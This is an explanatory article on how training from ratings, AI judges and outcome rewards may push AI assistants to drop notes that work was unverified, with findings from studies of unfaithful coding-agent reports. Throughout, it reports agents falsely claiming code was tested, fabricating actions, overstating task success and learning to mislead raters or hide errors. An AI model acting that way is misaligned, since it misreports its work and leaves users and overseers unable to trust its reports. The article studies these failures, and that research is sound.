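# Training pressures that teach models to omit notes that their output was not verified

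## What is a note that work was not verified, and how are models trained on ratings?

AI assistants, including chatbots and coding agents, often hand over work they have not checked, such as code they never ran or a summary of a source they never opened. A verification note tells the reader that the assistant did not make a particular check, for example "I did not run this" or "I have not seen the source". Developers train assistants partly on ratings from people and automatic scorers. These ratings could encourage or discourage verification notes, depending a good deal on how much of the assistant's work the rater can see.

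Suppose a user asks for a function that converts dates as people type them, such as "3 March 2025" or "03/04/25", to a standard form. The assistant cannot run code. It writes a plausible function and can then send the same code (a) alone, (b) with the sentence "I have not run this", or (c) with the words "tested and working".

Answer (b) contains a verification note. Answer (c) makes a false verification claim, meaning it asserts a check that never took place. Answer (a) asserts nothing false, and it is a silent omission only if the user would assume that the assistant had tried the function out. A programmer who knows that the chatbot cannot run code will not assume this, but someone whose coding agent normally runs its tests has good reason to assume that it did so this time.

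*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for work reports, the messages in which coding agents tell users what they did and what they established. A report is unfaithful if it contains false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results, and under the paper's labeling rules the absence of a test is not enough. Calling untested code "tested and working" would therefore count as unfaithful, but delivering the same code without comment would not. The claim "this handles every common date format" would also count if the agent's records didn't support it, even though it doesn't mention a check. A count of unfaithful reports therefore includes false verification claims and other overstatements, but by design it excludes silent omissions.

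The same distinctions apply when a user asks for a summary of a paper that the assistant cannot open, and the assistant works from the title and general knowledge of the field. It can send the summary alone, add "I have not seen the paper itself", or begin with "Having read the paper". Leaving out the note is arguably worse here than with the code, because a summary implies that someone read the paper, while offering a function doesn't imply that anyone tested it.

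*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, defines a check as a step in which the agent, already having a candidate solution, actively obtains outside evidence on whether it meets at least one requirement of the task. Running tests, executing the program on a concrete input, compiling it, and inspecting a file it produced all qualify, but a remark such as "looks correct" does not. A narrow check counts, but only for the property it covers, so a good note names the check. For example, an assistant that tried the date function only on "3 March 2025" can truthfully write "I ran this on one date and did not try two-digit years".

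*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a paper about the software that lets a model act, includes a prompt with this kind of instruction. Under the prompt, a checking agent that cannot run the decisive check must report "unverified", say what it could not check and why, and never assume that the work succeeds. For the date function, the report might read "unverified: two-digit years, because no Python interpreter is available".

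### Hedges and admissions of failure

A hedge is wording that lowers the confidence of a claim, such as "this should probably work". It expresses what the assistant believes, whereas a verification note describes what the assistant did. Linguists make a related distinction. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) classifies "I think" and "I believe" as expressions that lower the speaker's commitment. It puts evidential markers, such as "According to Wikipedia" or "I heard", in a separate category. These markers show where information came from and can make a claim stronger or weaker. A verification note is closer to an evidential marker than to a hedge because it shows where the claim did not come from.

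Even when a model is 95% sure of code it never ran, the note "I have not run this" is true and useful. A one-in-twenty chance of error is high for a function that someone is about to apply to a customer database, and trying it on a few dates takes a minute. The risk also compounds. If a program needs 20 such functions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Conversely, an assistant that did run the function on fifty dates might properly write "this probably covers your data", which expresses uncertainty about code it has tested.

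A well-calibrated model could therefore still omit the note. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration" to mean the match between a model's confidence and its actual performance. A model could write "95% confident" after every untested function, be right 95% of the time, and never mention that it hadn't run any of them.

Failure disclosure means admitting that an attempted solution is known to be wrong, as in "this function crashes on 29 February". *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model acknowledges a failed attempt, stays silent or presents the attempt as a success, and distinguishes this from correctness, calibration and self-correction. Unlike a failure disclosure, a verification note can accompany perfect code. A researcher can identify failed attempts with an answer key, but needs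 to know what the model did to identify skipped checks. Most experiments relevant to verification notes measured hedges or failure disclosures, so their results apply by analogy, more closely in some cases than in others.

### From written examples to ratings

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe for turning a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers first collect questions with well-written answers and train the model to imitate the answers by predicting them piece by piece. They leave the questions out of the training objective so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions. Nobody grades the model's output at this stage, and it picks up verification notes to the extent that the examples contain them. An expert who wrote a date function for such a dataset and ran it before submitting it would have no reason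 to add "I have not run this". A model that copied the form of that answer would also omit the note, even though it had not run anything.

The next step is to collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer a rater preferred. The rater typically reads a conversation followed by two candidate replies and compares them on a scale, such as from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Training usually reduces this rating to a record of which answer won. Lambert points out that the winner need not be correct, only better than the other answer. If both answers contain the same date function and one adds "I have not run this", that sentence is the only difference the rater can judge.

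Human ratings are too slow and costly to use on every answer during training, so developers fit a reward model, a model trained on preference data to score answers. It usually starts as a copy of the assistant, with the part that produces words replaced by a part that produces one number. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The standard version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that

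P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. If raters picked the bare code over the code with the note 60% of the time (an invented figure), the best-fitting gap would be about 0.4 points in favor of the bare code. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

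The next step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the answers. A penalty normally keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the version it started from. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but the training signal still comes from the raters' choices.

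In this basic form, the rater sees only the prompt and two answers, and the reward model takes only x and y as input. Neither has a record of what the assistant did, so r(x, y) gives an answer that ends "tested and working" the same score whether the assistant ran fifty successful tests or none. A careful grader could still catch the false claim in the running example, because the assistant there cannot run code. When the assistant has a code tool, the grader cannot tell from the text alone whether it ran the tests.

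### AI judges, rubrics and outcome-only rewards

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Lambert reproduces a typical judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which instructs the judge to be impartial, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, ignore length, and choose answer A, answer B or a tie. Much of the appeal is the low cost. Lambert estimates that a comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge. The judge can replace the raters who produce preference data, or it can score answers directly during reinforcement learning. Developers can also give it written principles to apply, which is one way a specification, a developer's published statement of how its models should behave, can affect training. The judge sees whatever the developer puts in its prompt, which in the MT-Bench version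 is the user's question and the two answers.

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt and labels each by importance. In one of the paper's scoring methods, an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0 and important ones 0.7. A short rubric for the date function might have two essential criteria (it accepts day-first dates, and it rejects impossible ones such as 31 April) and one important criterion, that the answer makes clear whether the assistant ran the code. If the function meets both essential criteria, the code alone scores 2.0 out of 2.7, or 0.74. The code with the note scores 1.0. The code with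 "tested and working" also scores 1.0, because the judge has only the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and nothing in them shows that the statement is false. Without the third criterion, all three answers would score the same.

An outcome-only reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final result passes an automatic check. For the date function, a program could run the code against hidden tests and return 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues show that such a reward is the rubric formula with a single criterion of weight one. The program runs the check that the assistant could not run, but the sentence next to the code does not affect the score. Feng and colleagues use a reward of this kind, which scores success at the task and does not directly reward admitting failure.

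GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is an algorithm often used to update a model from such scores. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores each, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt. If 4 of 16 date functions pass their tests, the average score is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above the average and each failing answer is 0.25 below. The original version of GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is about 0.43 here, giving +1.73 and −0.58. If all 16 pass, the differences are zero and the scores don't change the model. When an answer gets a single score for its final result, every word in it gets the same credit, so a sentence such as "I have not run this" becomes more or less likely along with the code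 beside it. GRPO works equally well with scores from a reward model or a rubric.

### When the grader sees what the model did

Agents that use tools leave a record of their commands and the results, often called a trajectory. Graders were comparing trajectories before ChatGPT existed. In the 2017 work that Lambert treats as the field's main early reference, they compared stretches of play in Atari games. In current training with tools, the agent acts over many steps, and a grader or an automatic check then gives the completed trajectory a single reward. Developers choose how much of the trajectory a grader reads. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) proposes using pairs of whole trajectories as preference data for reward models that score every turn and tool call as well as the final message.

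*ParaAgent* (2026) describes a judge with access to the record. The judge is given the user's task, the tool results and the final answer, and it returns verdicts on quality, usefulness and faithfulness. An answer is faithful if the tool results support what it claims to have got from them. An answer that passes on all three counts earns 1.5, and one with unsupported claims earns at most 0. That cap should apply to an answer that says "Tested and working" when the record contains no test. However, the honest version of the paper summary might score no better, because an information-seeking task answered without any tool evidence receives −0.5, and the stated rule has no exception for an answer that openly says the assistant never saw the paper.

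Access to the record helps only if the grader uses it. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a claimed accomplishment without checking the supporting records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on its feedback may reinforce the habit.

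## How often do assistants present unchecked work as checked?

False verification claims are easier to count than silent omissions. A researcher can find a false claim by comparing what the assistant wrote with a record of what it did. For a silent omission, the researcher must also decide whether the reader would have assumed the check was done, which the record doesn't show. The most relevant studies count various kinds of false or unsupported statements, and none gives a rate for silent omissions.

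### Work reports from real coding sessions

The most direct figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%). The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random, took one complete report from each session that had one, and excluded reports that were outside the study's scope or whose scope they could not settle. One author compared each remaining report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another checked the labels. Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

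Given the sample size, chance alone could shift the figure by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction. Other uncertainties are probably larger. Some claims could not be resolved because records were missing or inconclusive, but the reports containing them still counted toward the total, so the true share in the sample could be higher. The developers had also opted in to logging and worked in public repositories, so the sample consists of early adopters and excludes private company code. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all coding agents.

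The figure does not measure silent omission, which the labeling rules exclude. A report that delivered an untested function without comment would count among the 273 with no unfaithful claim. The figure also does not isolate false verification claims, because the 162 can include reports whose only fault was a wrong number or a mistaken explanation of a bug. A researcher could probably measure the rate of silent omission from the same material by selecting the reports on code that the agent never ran and counting how many mention that it was not run.

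In a separate part of the study, Yang and colleagues classified unfaithful claims by subject. They started from 1,221 passages that an earlier study by Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They were able to classify 339 claims. A claim could fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

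| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when the folder held ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
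| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called the live service healthy because of a result for an older version |

Two narrower groups within these categories concern checks most directly. In 21 claims (6.2%) the agent misreported the outcome of a check, and in 56 (16.5%) it treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. One agent ran a linter, a program that scans code for errors and style problems, and kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean", although that line showed only that the linter had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

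In both cases the agent had made a real check and reported more than the check established. Yang and colleagues suggest that the plugin report should have described the mock test and added that startup in the real program was still unchecked. That verification note would have told the user what to try next. However, the way the researchers chose their cases may exaggerate this pattern, because a user quickly notices that a plugin hangs but may never learn that an agent invented a test of code that happens to work.

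Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because some long cases raised the averages. In a tenth of cases, the agent worked for more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and testing. They also include repairs that the work would have needed even if the agent had reported it accurately, so they overstate the agent time added by the inaccurate report alone. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other SWE-chat sessions, though broken software may explain part of the difference.

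Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the agent's earlier records, and judge whether the records support it. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% for the baseline. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful, compared with 78.75% for the baseline. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42% on macro-F1, which accounts for both missed claims and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally.

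The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published error rates imply that about 480, or one in five, were unfaithful. By that estimate, FaithDetector missed about 60 of the unfaithful claims and the baseline missed about 195. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from applying too strict a standard. For example, one agent said that an installation command had created a file, which the command normally does. The human annotators accepted the statement, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

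Even a perfect detector that compares claims with records would miss an omission, because there is no claim to compare. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favor leaving things out.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used some of the same data but found a much lower rate, with severe "overselling" in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. An AI judge applied a rubric that counts any claim that something works or passes when the agent never tested it, unless the agent named the specific gap. A note that the browser interface is untested qualifies for this exception for the interface, but a general invitation to report problems does not.

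To count as severe, the overselling also had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. A second AI model then argued against each severe verdict, which should have removed some false alarms. In one of the rubric's worked examples, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login that it could not pass. The rubric classes this as overselling, but not as severe. The 1.8% and 37% figures are compatible because the first counts sessions with severe overselling and the second counts reports with any unfaithful claim. The AI judge also starts from what the agent asserted, so it would normally not flag code delivered without comment.

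### Requests that the assistant could not carry out

Chatbots without tools are a cleaner case, because any claim they make to have run code or opened a link must be false. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) studied chats from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no tools. The researchers used AI models to screen 11,429 Python conversations, reviewed the likely candidates by hand, and found 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability that the assistant lacked. The most common was internet access, in 221 conversations, and 84 involved running code.

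Some replies were what O'Brien and colleagues call fabricated compliance. One user asked the assistant to test its code, if it could, before submitting it, and the assistant falsely claimed to have tested the code against another website. In a different conversation, it described a file on GitHub and falsely said it was doing so "after reviewing" the file.

In other replies, the assistant gave an answer without saying how it had reached it. When one user asked for the Earth's effective temperature, the assistant worked through the problem and arrived at about 0.6 kelvin, whereas the conventional answer is roughly 255 kelvin. The user moved on to the next question. O'Brien and colleagues do not treat such replies as fabrications, because the assistant never claimed to have run a program. But someone who asks a programming assistant for a computed result may well assume that a program computed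 it, and in that case the reply is a silent omission.

The study gives no rate for either kind of reply. It counts only explicit refusals, such as "I cannot run the code", which are much like verification notes because they tell the user that a step did not take place. An automatic search for such phrases found them in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. In some of the other 312, the assistant included a caveat that the search missed, and in others it wrote a script for the user to run, so not all of them are silent omissions or fabrications.

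Assistants refused most often when users asked for pictures, sound or other output that text cannot easily imitate (62.9%), compared with 35.7% for running code and 25.3% for internet access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how easy the result is to fake. An assistant in a text-only chat can write a plausible summary of a page it never opened, but it cannot produce a picture. Part of the gap arises because they excluded requests for pictures or code execution when the user seemed content with a program instead, which raised the share of refusals among the remaining conversations.

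Fabricated runs appear to be much rarer when models solve well-defined textbook problems. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 atmospheric science problems. The models either answered in prose or wrote a program for the researchers' software to run. They could not run code themselves in either format, so any claim to have done so was false.

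Ran and colleagues searched the answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 responses, and two AI annotators and two human experts reviewed them, confirming ten as fabrications. Eight came from the two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate science, and two came from Qwen-3.6-27B. The search found none in the frontier models. Eight model configurations answering 436 problems three times in both formats would produce nearly 21,000 responses, so about one response in 2,000 was a confirmed fabrication.

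This is a lower bound, since the search relied on particular wording and did not cover the models' reasoning. The tasks also gave models little reason to mention testing, because they asked for a number or a program rather than a report. The frontier models sometimes misdescribed their methods. On a problem about how emissions spread through the air, GPT-5.5 claimed to use the required set of coefficients but calculated with a different set. It did not claim to have checked its work, but its explanation would still have misled a reader about how it got the answer.

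### Agents that vouch for their own code

Agents with tools can run their code, so their claims to have tested it are often true. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared 61 of the agents' final reports with the session records. Agents said the work was complete in 40 reports, and the records contradicted nine of those claims. They admitted partial completion or failure in the other 21, and the records contradicted none of these admissions.

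In four of the nine contradicted reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A false claim like this is easy to make when an agent has tested earlier versions and then changed the code. In another report, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, and said every citation led to a source. One round earlier, it had scored 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and received feedback that no citations matched.

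If the nine contradictions had been spread at random among the 61 reports, all of them would have been in the confident group only about 1.6% of the time. Some of the link between confidence and contradiction is to be expected, because an agent that admits it did not finish makes fewer claims that a record can contradict. The candid reports were also more like admissions of failure than notes that work was unchecked. Wang and colleagues did not count how many mentioned a missing test. They also counted a report as unsupported only when the records contradicted it, so reports that simply didn't mention missing checks were again not counted.

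The agents that these coding agents modified also misreported their work. In 13 of 33 such projects, the delivered agent claimed at least one result that its logs or files contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once when it had never applied it to the local files.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. Each combination worked through six small coding scenarios three times. Parikh compared each agent's final message with its command log and flagged runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files while writing almost nothing to the user. Google's Gemini CLI had 5 flagged runs out of 18, and Anthropic's Claude Code had 2. Most combinations had none.

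The published count merges the three behaviors, so Gemini CLI made false claims about tests in at most 5 runs. The samples are also small, so an agent with no flagged runs in 18 could still behave this way up to about 15% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Even so, the result suggests that flagrant cases are uncommon in most current agents, at least on small tasks. In the same scenarios, most combinations never took a shortcut and reported the job as done.

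Some agents left out inconvenient facts far more often than others. Parikh had the user insist on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code did this in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Gemini CLI but in all six in a different harness, so whether an agent mentions a contradiction can depend on the software around the model as well as on the model's training.

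These agents failed to mention a contradiction rather than a missing check, but the same method would work for both. Parikh put the relevant fact in the repository and so knew what an informative answer should mention. To test whether agents disclose missing checks, researchers could remove their ability to run tests partway through a task and count how many final messages mention this.

### What might cause it

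In April 2025, before these counts, the research lab Transluce examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Transluce reported that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and elaborately justified the fabrications when users confronted it. OpenAI has since released several newer generations of models, but Transluce's hypotheses are still a useful list of possible causes.

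One possible cause is imitation. Programmers who publish code have usually run it, and those who write "I tested this" have usually done so. A model trained on such text can learn to write the same sentence, or to leave out any note that the code is untested. If imitation is the main cause, the behavior should be present before any training on scores, and training on examples with accurate notes should remove much of it.

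Ratings could have a similar effect if raters prefer answers that sound tested. In that case, a reward model should score the date function from the earlier example higher without the note, even though the code is identical. Notes should become rarer as training against that reward model continues.

Outcome-based training can discourage notes that work was not verified, even without a preference for answers that omit them. OpenAI reports that it trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. When the score depends only on whether the final result is right, admitting that the work is unchecked does not raise it, and a confident guess sometimes passes. If a model trains with a code tool, the sentence "I ran this" would often be true during training, and the model might then repeat it in a chat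 where it has no tool. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the tool and one without, then ask both for code in a chat where neither can run it and compare how often each claims to have done so.

The remaining possible cause is lost reasoning. In some systems, the software removes a model's chain of thought from the conversation before the next turn. If the user then asks "How did you test this?", the model no longer has the reasoning behind its earlier answer and may invent a plausible account. This could explain false answers to follow-up questions, but not a false claim of "tested and working" in the first reply. It is the easiest cause to test, because a developer can leave the reasoning in the conversation and see whether the false answers stop, without retraining the model.

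In the older chats, which predate OpenAI's first o-series model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 claimed to have tested code and read web pages. So the behavior requires neither o-series training nor the loss of a hidden chain of thought, although both could make it more common. The chats don't show whether the behavior came from imitating human text or from human ratings, because OpenAI had used both to train the two models.

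Yang and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting to be a growing share of the problems developers raised with coding agents. Tang and colleagues suggested that current rewards favor correct code and answers that sound complete. The growing share is weak evidence for this explanation, since other problems may have become rarer and agents may have taken on longer tasks. Yang and colleagues propose testing the explanation by training agents with feedback on individual claims while keeping the tasks fixed.

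A more general test would compare copies of one model saved after each stage of training, first on written examples, then on ratings, then on outcomes. Each copy would do the same tasks in the same harness, with and without a code tool. The researcher would need to count false verification claims and missing notes separately, because a stage could make false claims rarer by teaching the model to leave out "tested and working" without adding a note that the work was unchecked. A jump in either count after one stage would not show which part of that stage caused it. To find out whether the scores were responsible, a developer could repeat the stage and change only the scoring, so that an answer with an accurate note got the same score as an otherwise identical answer without one.

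## How could ratings teach a model to leave the note out?

If raters even slightly prefer answers without the note, training can make the note rare, because training amplifies small differences in score. The numbers in the derivation below are invented for illustration, except for the typical range of one training setting.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters choose the date function alone (the bare answer) over the same function with "I have not run this" 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the bare answer then scores higher by d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points. The reward model would learn the same gap if only a fifth of raters minded the note and always chose the bare answer, while the rest chose at random, because the bare answer would still win 60% of the time (20% plus half of 80%).

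### How training amplifies a small preference

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Let n₀ be the chance that the starting model writes the note and n the chance after training. With the bare answer's score set to zero, training maximizes

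−d·n − β [n ln(n/n₀) + (1 − n) ln((1 − n)/(1 − n₀))].

The first term is the average score lost to notes. The bracket is the divergence, which is zero when n equals n₀ and grows as they separate. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of n:

n/(1 − n) = n₀/(1 − n₀) × e^(−d/β).

This is the two-answer case of a result in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) that holds for any set of answers. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one. With β = 0.1, the odds of a note shrink by a factor of e^4.05, or about 57.7. A model that wrote the note half the time would then write it about 1.7% of the time.

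*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the same result in terms of the raters' choices, showing that training raises the odds of their preferences to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 against the note become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The paper reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 would amplify the preference even more. With β = 1, the trained model would write the note 40% of the time, as often as raters preferred it.

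The starting model matters too. The table gives the share of answers with a note after training with β = 0.1.

| Raters choosing the bare answer | Model starts at 50% | Model starts at 90% | Model starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 40% | 86% | 99% |
| 55% | 12% | 55% | 93% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 14% | 63% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

A more accurate reward model would not solve the problem. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that training amplifies the majority's preference even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without any drift penalty, a 51% preference is enough to make a model always give the majority's answer. Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum and therefore the same problem.

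Experiments on sycophancy, a related behavior in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, support this mechanism. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimization makes a behavior more common when answers that show it are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. For each test question, they had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

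The researchers then generated several new responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. This supports the claim that a gap in scores can change a model's behavior, but the size of the gap for verification notes would have to be measured separately, from the preferences of raters and reward models.

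### Why real training may stop short

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but most of the improvement comes well before that. In the example, a model that has gone from writing the note half the time to writing it 10% of the time has already made about 93% of the available improvement. Going from 10% to 1.7% adds little, and differences in code quality will usually affect the score far more. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because training is still moving toward a biased optimum.

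Notes also become harder to train away as they become rarer. GRPO can penalize a note only if at least one answer in the group contains it. If 1.7% of answers have the note, about three quarters of 16-answer groups will have none.

The reward model might also fail to learn how much raters penalize the note. It is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and few pairs of real answers differ by only one sentence. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and flaws in the learned reward could alter the predicted amplification. These errors could make the reward model penalize the note less or more than the raters did.

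Raters probably like the note more on some prompts than on others. They might welcome "I have not run this" beside a script that deletes customer records and find it tiresome beside a two-line example. If the reward model learns this difference, training could keep the note in the first case and remove it in the second, which might be close to what users want.

### When raters sometimes find the defect

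Some raters try the code. If it fails, an answer that admitted it was untested should lose less than one that didn't. Let q be the chance that the code has a defect and the rater finds it, and let L be the number of points the note would then have saved. Omitting the note gains d every time and costs L with probability q, so on average omission pays when

d > qL.

If L = 3, the difference is enough on its own to win 95% of comparisons. At q = 0.05, the expected loss from omitting the note is 0.15 points, which is less than 0.405, so omitting it scores higher on average. At q = 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6 points, so including the note scores higher. The break-even value is q = 0.135.

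Careful raters may not be enough to prevent omission, because q depends on the model's error rate as well as the rater's detection rate. If only one function in ten is defective, a rater who finds every defect still gives q = 0.1, and leaving out the note still earns a higher rating on average. Training therefore puts more pressure on more reliable models to drop the note, provided that raters dislike it as much as before.

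The condition also assumes that training averages points. Preference data records only which answer won, so losing by a wide margin counts no more than losing by a narrow one. In the example, the bare answer wins 60% of comparisons when the rater finds no defect and about 7% when the rater finds one. With q = 0.2, it wins 49.4% overall, so the comparisons barely favor the note, whereas the averaged points clearly favored it. The break-even value of q rises from 0.135 to about 0.19. If q is below one in six, the bare answer wins most comparisons however large L is, because the rater finds no defect in more than five sixths of them, and 60% of five sixths is half.

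Training can also lower q. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rate at which people approved incorrect answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The models had become more convincing without becoming better at the tasks. The study measured missed errors, which make q small, but it did not measure verification notes.

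A rater can also penalize silence without finding a defect, if the rater suspects that the silence hides one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can run an installation normally, skip it, or add an instruction that hides any error messages. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. When the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training on the ratings favors hiding errors. In the paper's experiments, the agent's behavior changed at the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

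Hiding an error is closer to withholding a failure disclosure than to omitting a verification note, but a rater's suspicion should have a similar effect in both cases. A rater who assumes that code is untested unless the answer says otherwise has less reason to prefer an answer that leaves the note out. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, though they call this unrealistic. In another of their examples, the rater is too suspicious, and the feedback teaches the agent to prove that an installation succeeded by producing a long log that the rater would rather not read. An overly suspicious code reviewer might similarly get pages of test output instead of a one-line note.

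### Disliking the note and associating it with weak answers

Raters who have nothing against the note could produce the same 60%. Suppose that assistants mostly write it when they are having trouble with the task, so that 60% of the functions with notes are correct, compared with 80% of those without. The raters always pick a correct function over an incorrect one and choose at random when both are correct or both are incorrect. The function without a note is the only correct one in 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4). In another 56%, the two are equally good and the one without a note wins half the time, which brings its total to 60%.

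A reward model that could assess the code perfectly would attribute these wins to the code and give the note no weight. A weaker one might treat the note as a sign of poor code and learn to deduct the same 0.405 points for it. The assistant could then raise its score during training by leaving out the note, without fixing the code.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes this kind of error as a path from a spurious feature, such as length or style, to the predicted score. The paper proposes a reward model that filters such features out. This would only partly fix the problem for verification notes, because a filter that treated the note as style would stop the reward model from penalizing the note, but also from rewarding it for being useful to the reader.

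A researcher who compares the average scores of answers with and without notes cannot tell whether the reward model penalizes the note or the weaker code beside it. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to isolate the effect of a single feature. A language model is asked to change only that feature in each answer, then to change it back in the rewritten version, and the researcher compares the scores of the two rewrites. The second rewrite is needed because rewriting often makes other changes, such as correcting typos, that could also affect the score. Across several reward models and features, these estimates differed substantially from simple comparisons of averages.

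Scoring the same answer with and without a verification note would show whether the note lowers the score, but not why. Leng and colleagues found such an effect for stated confidence, a form of hedging. Reward models gave higher scores to the more confident version of otherwise identical answers. Raters may have liked confidence, or confident answers may have been better on average in the training data. To test which explanation holds for notes, a researcher could show the same pairs to human raters. If the raters have no preference but the reward model scores the version with the note lower, the model has probably learned to associate notes with worse answers.

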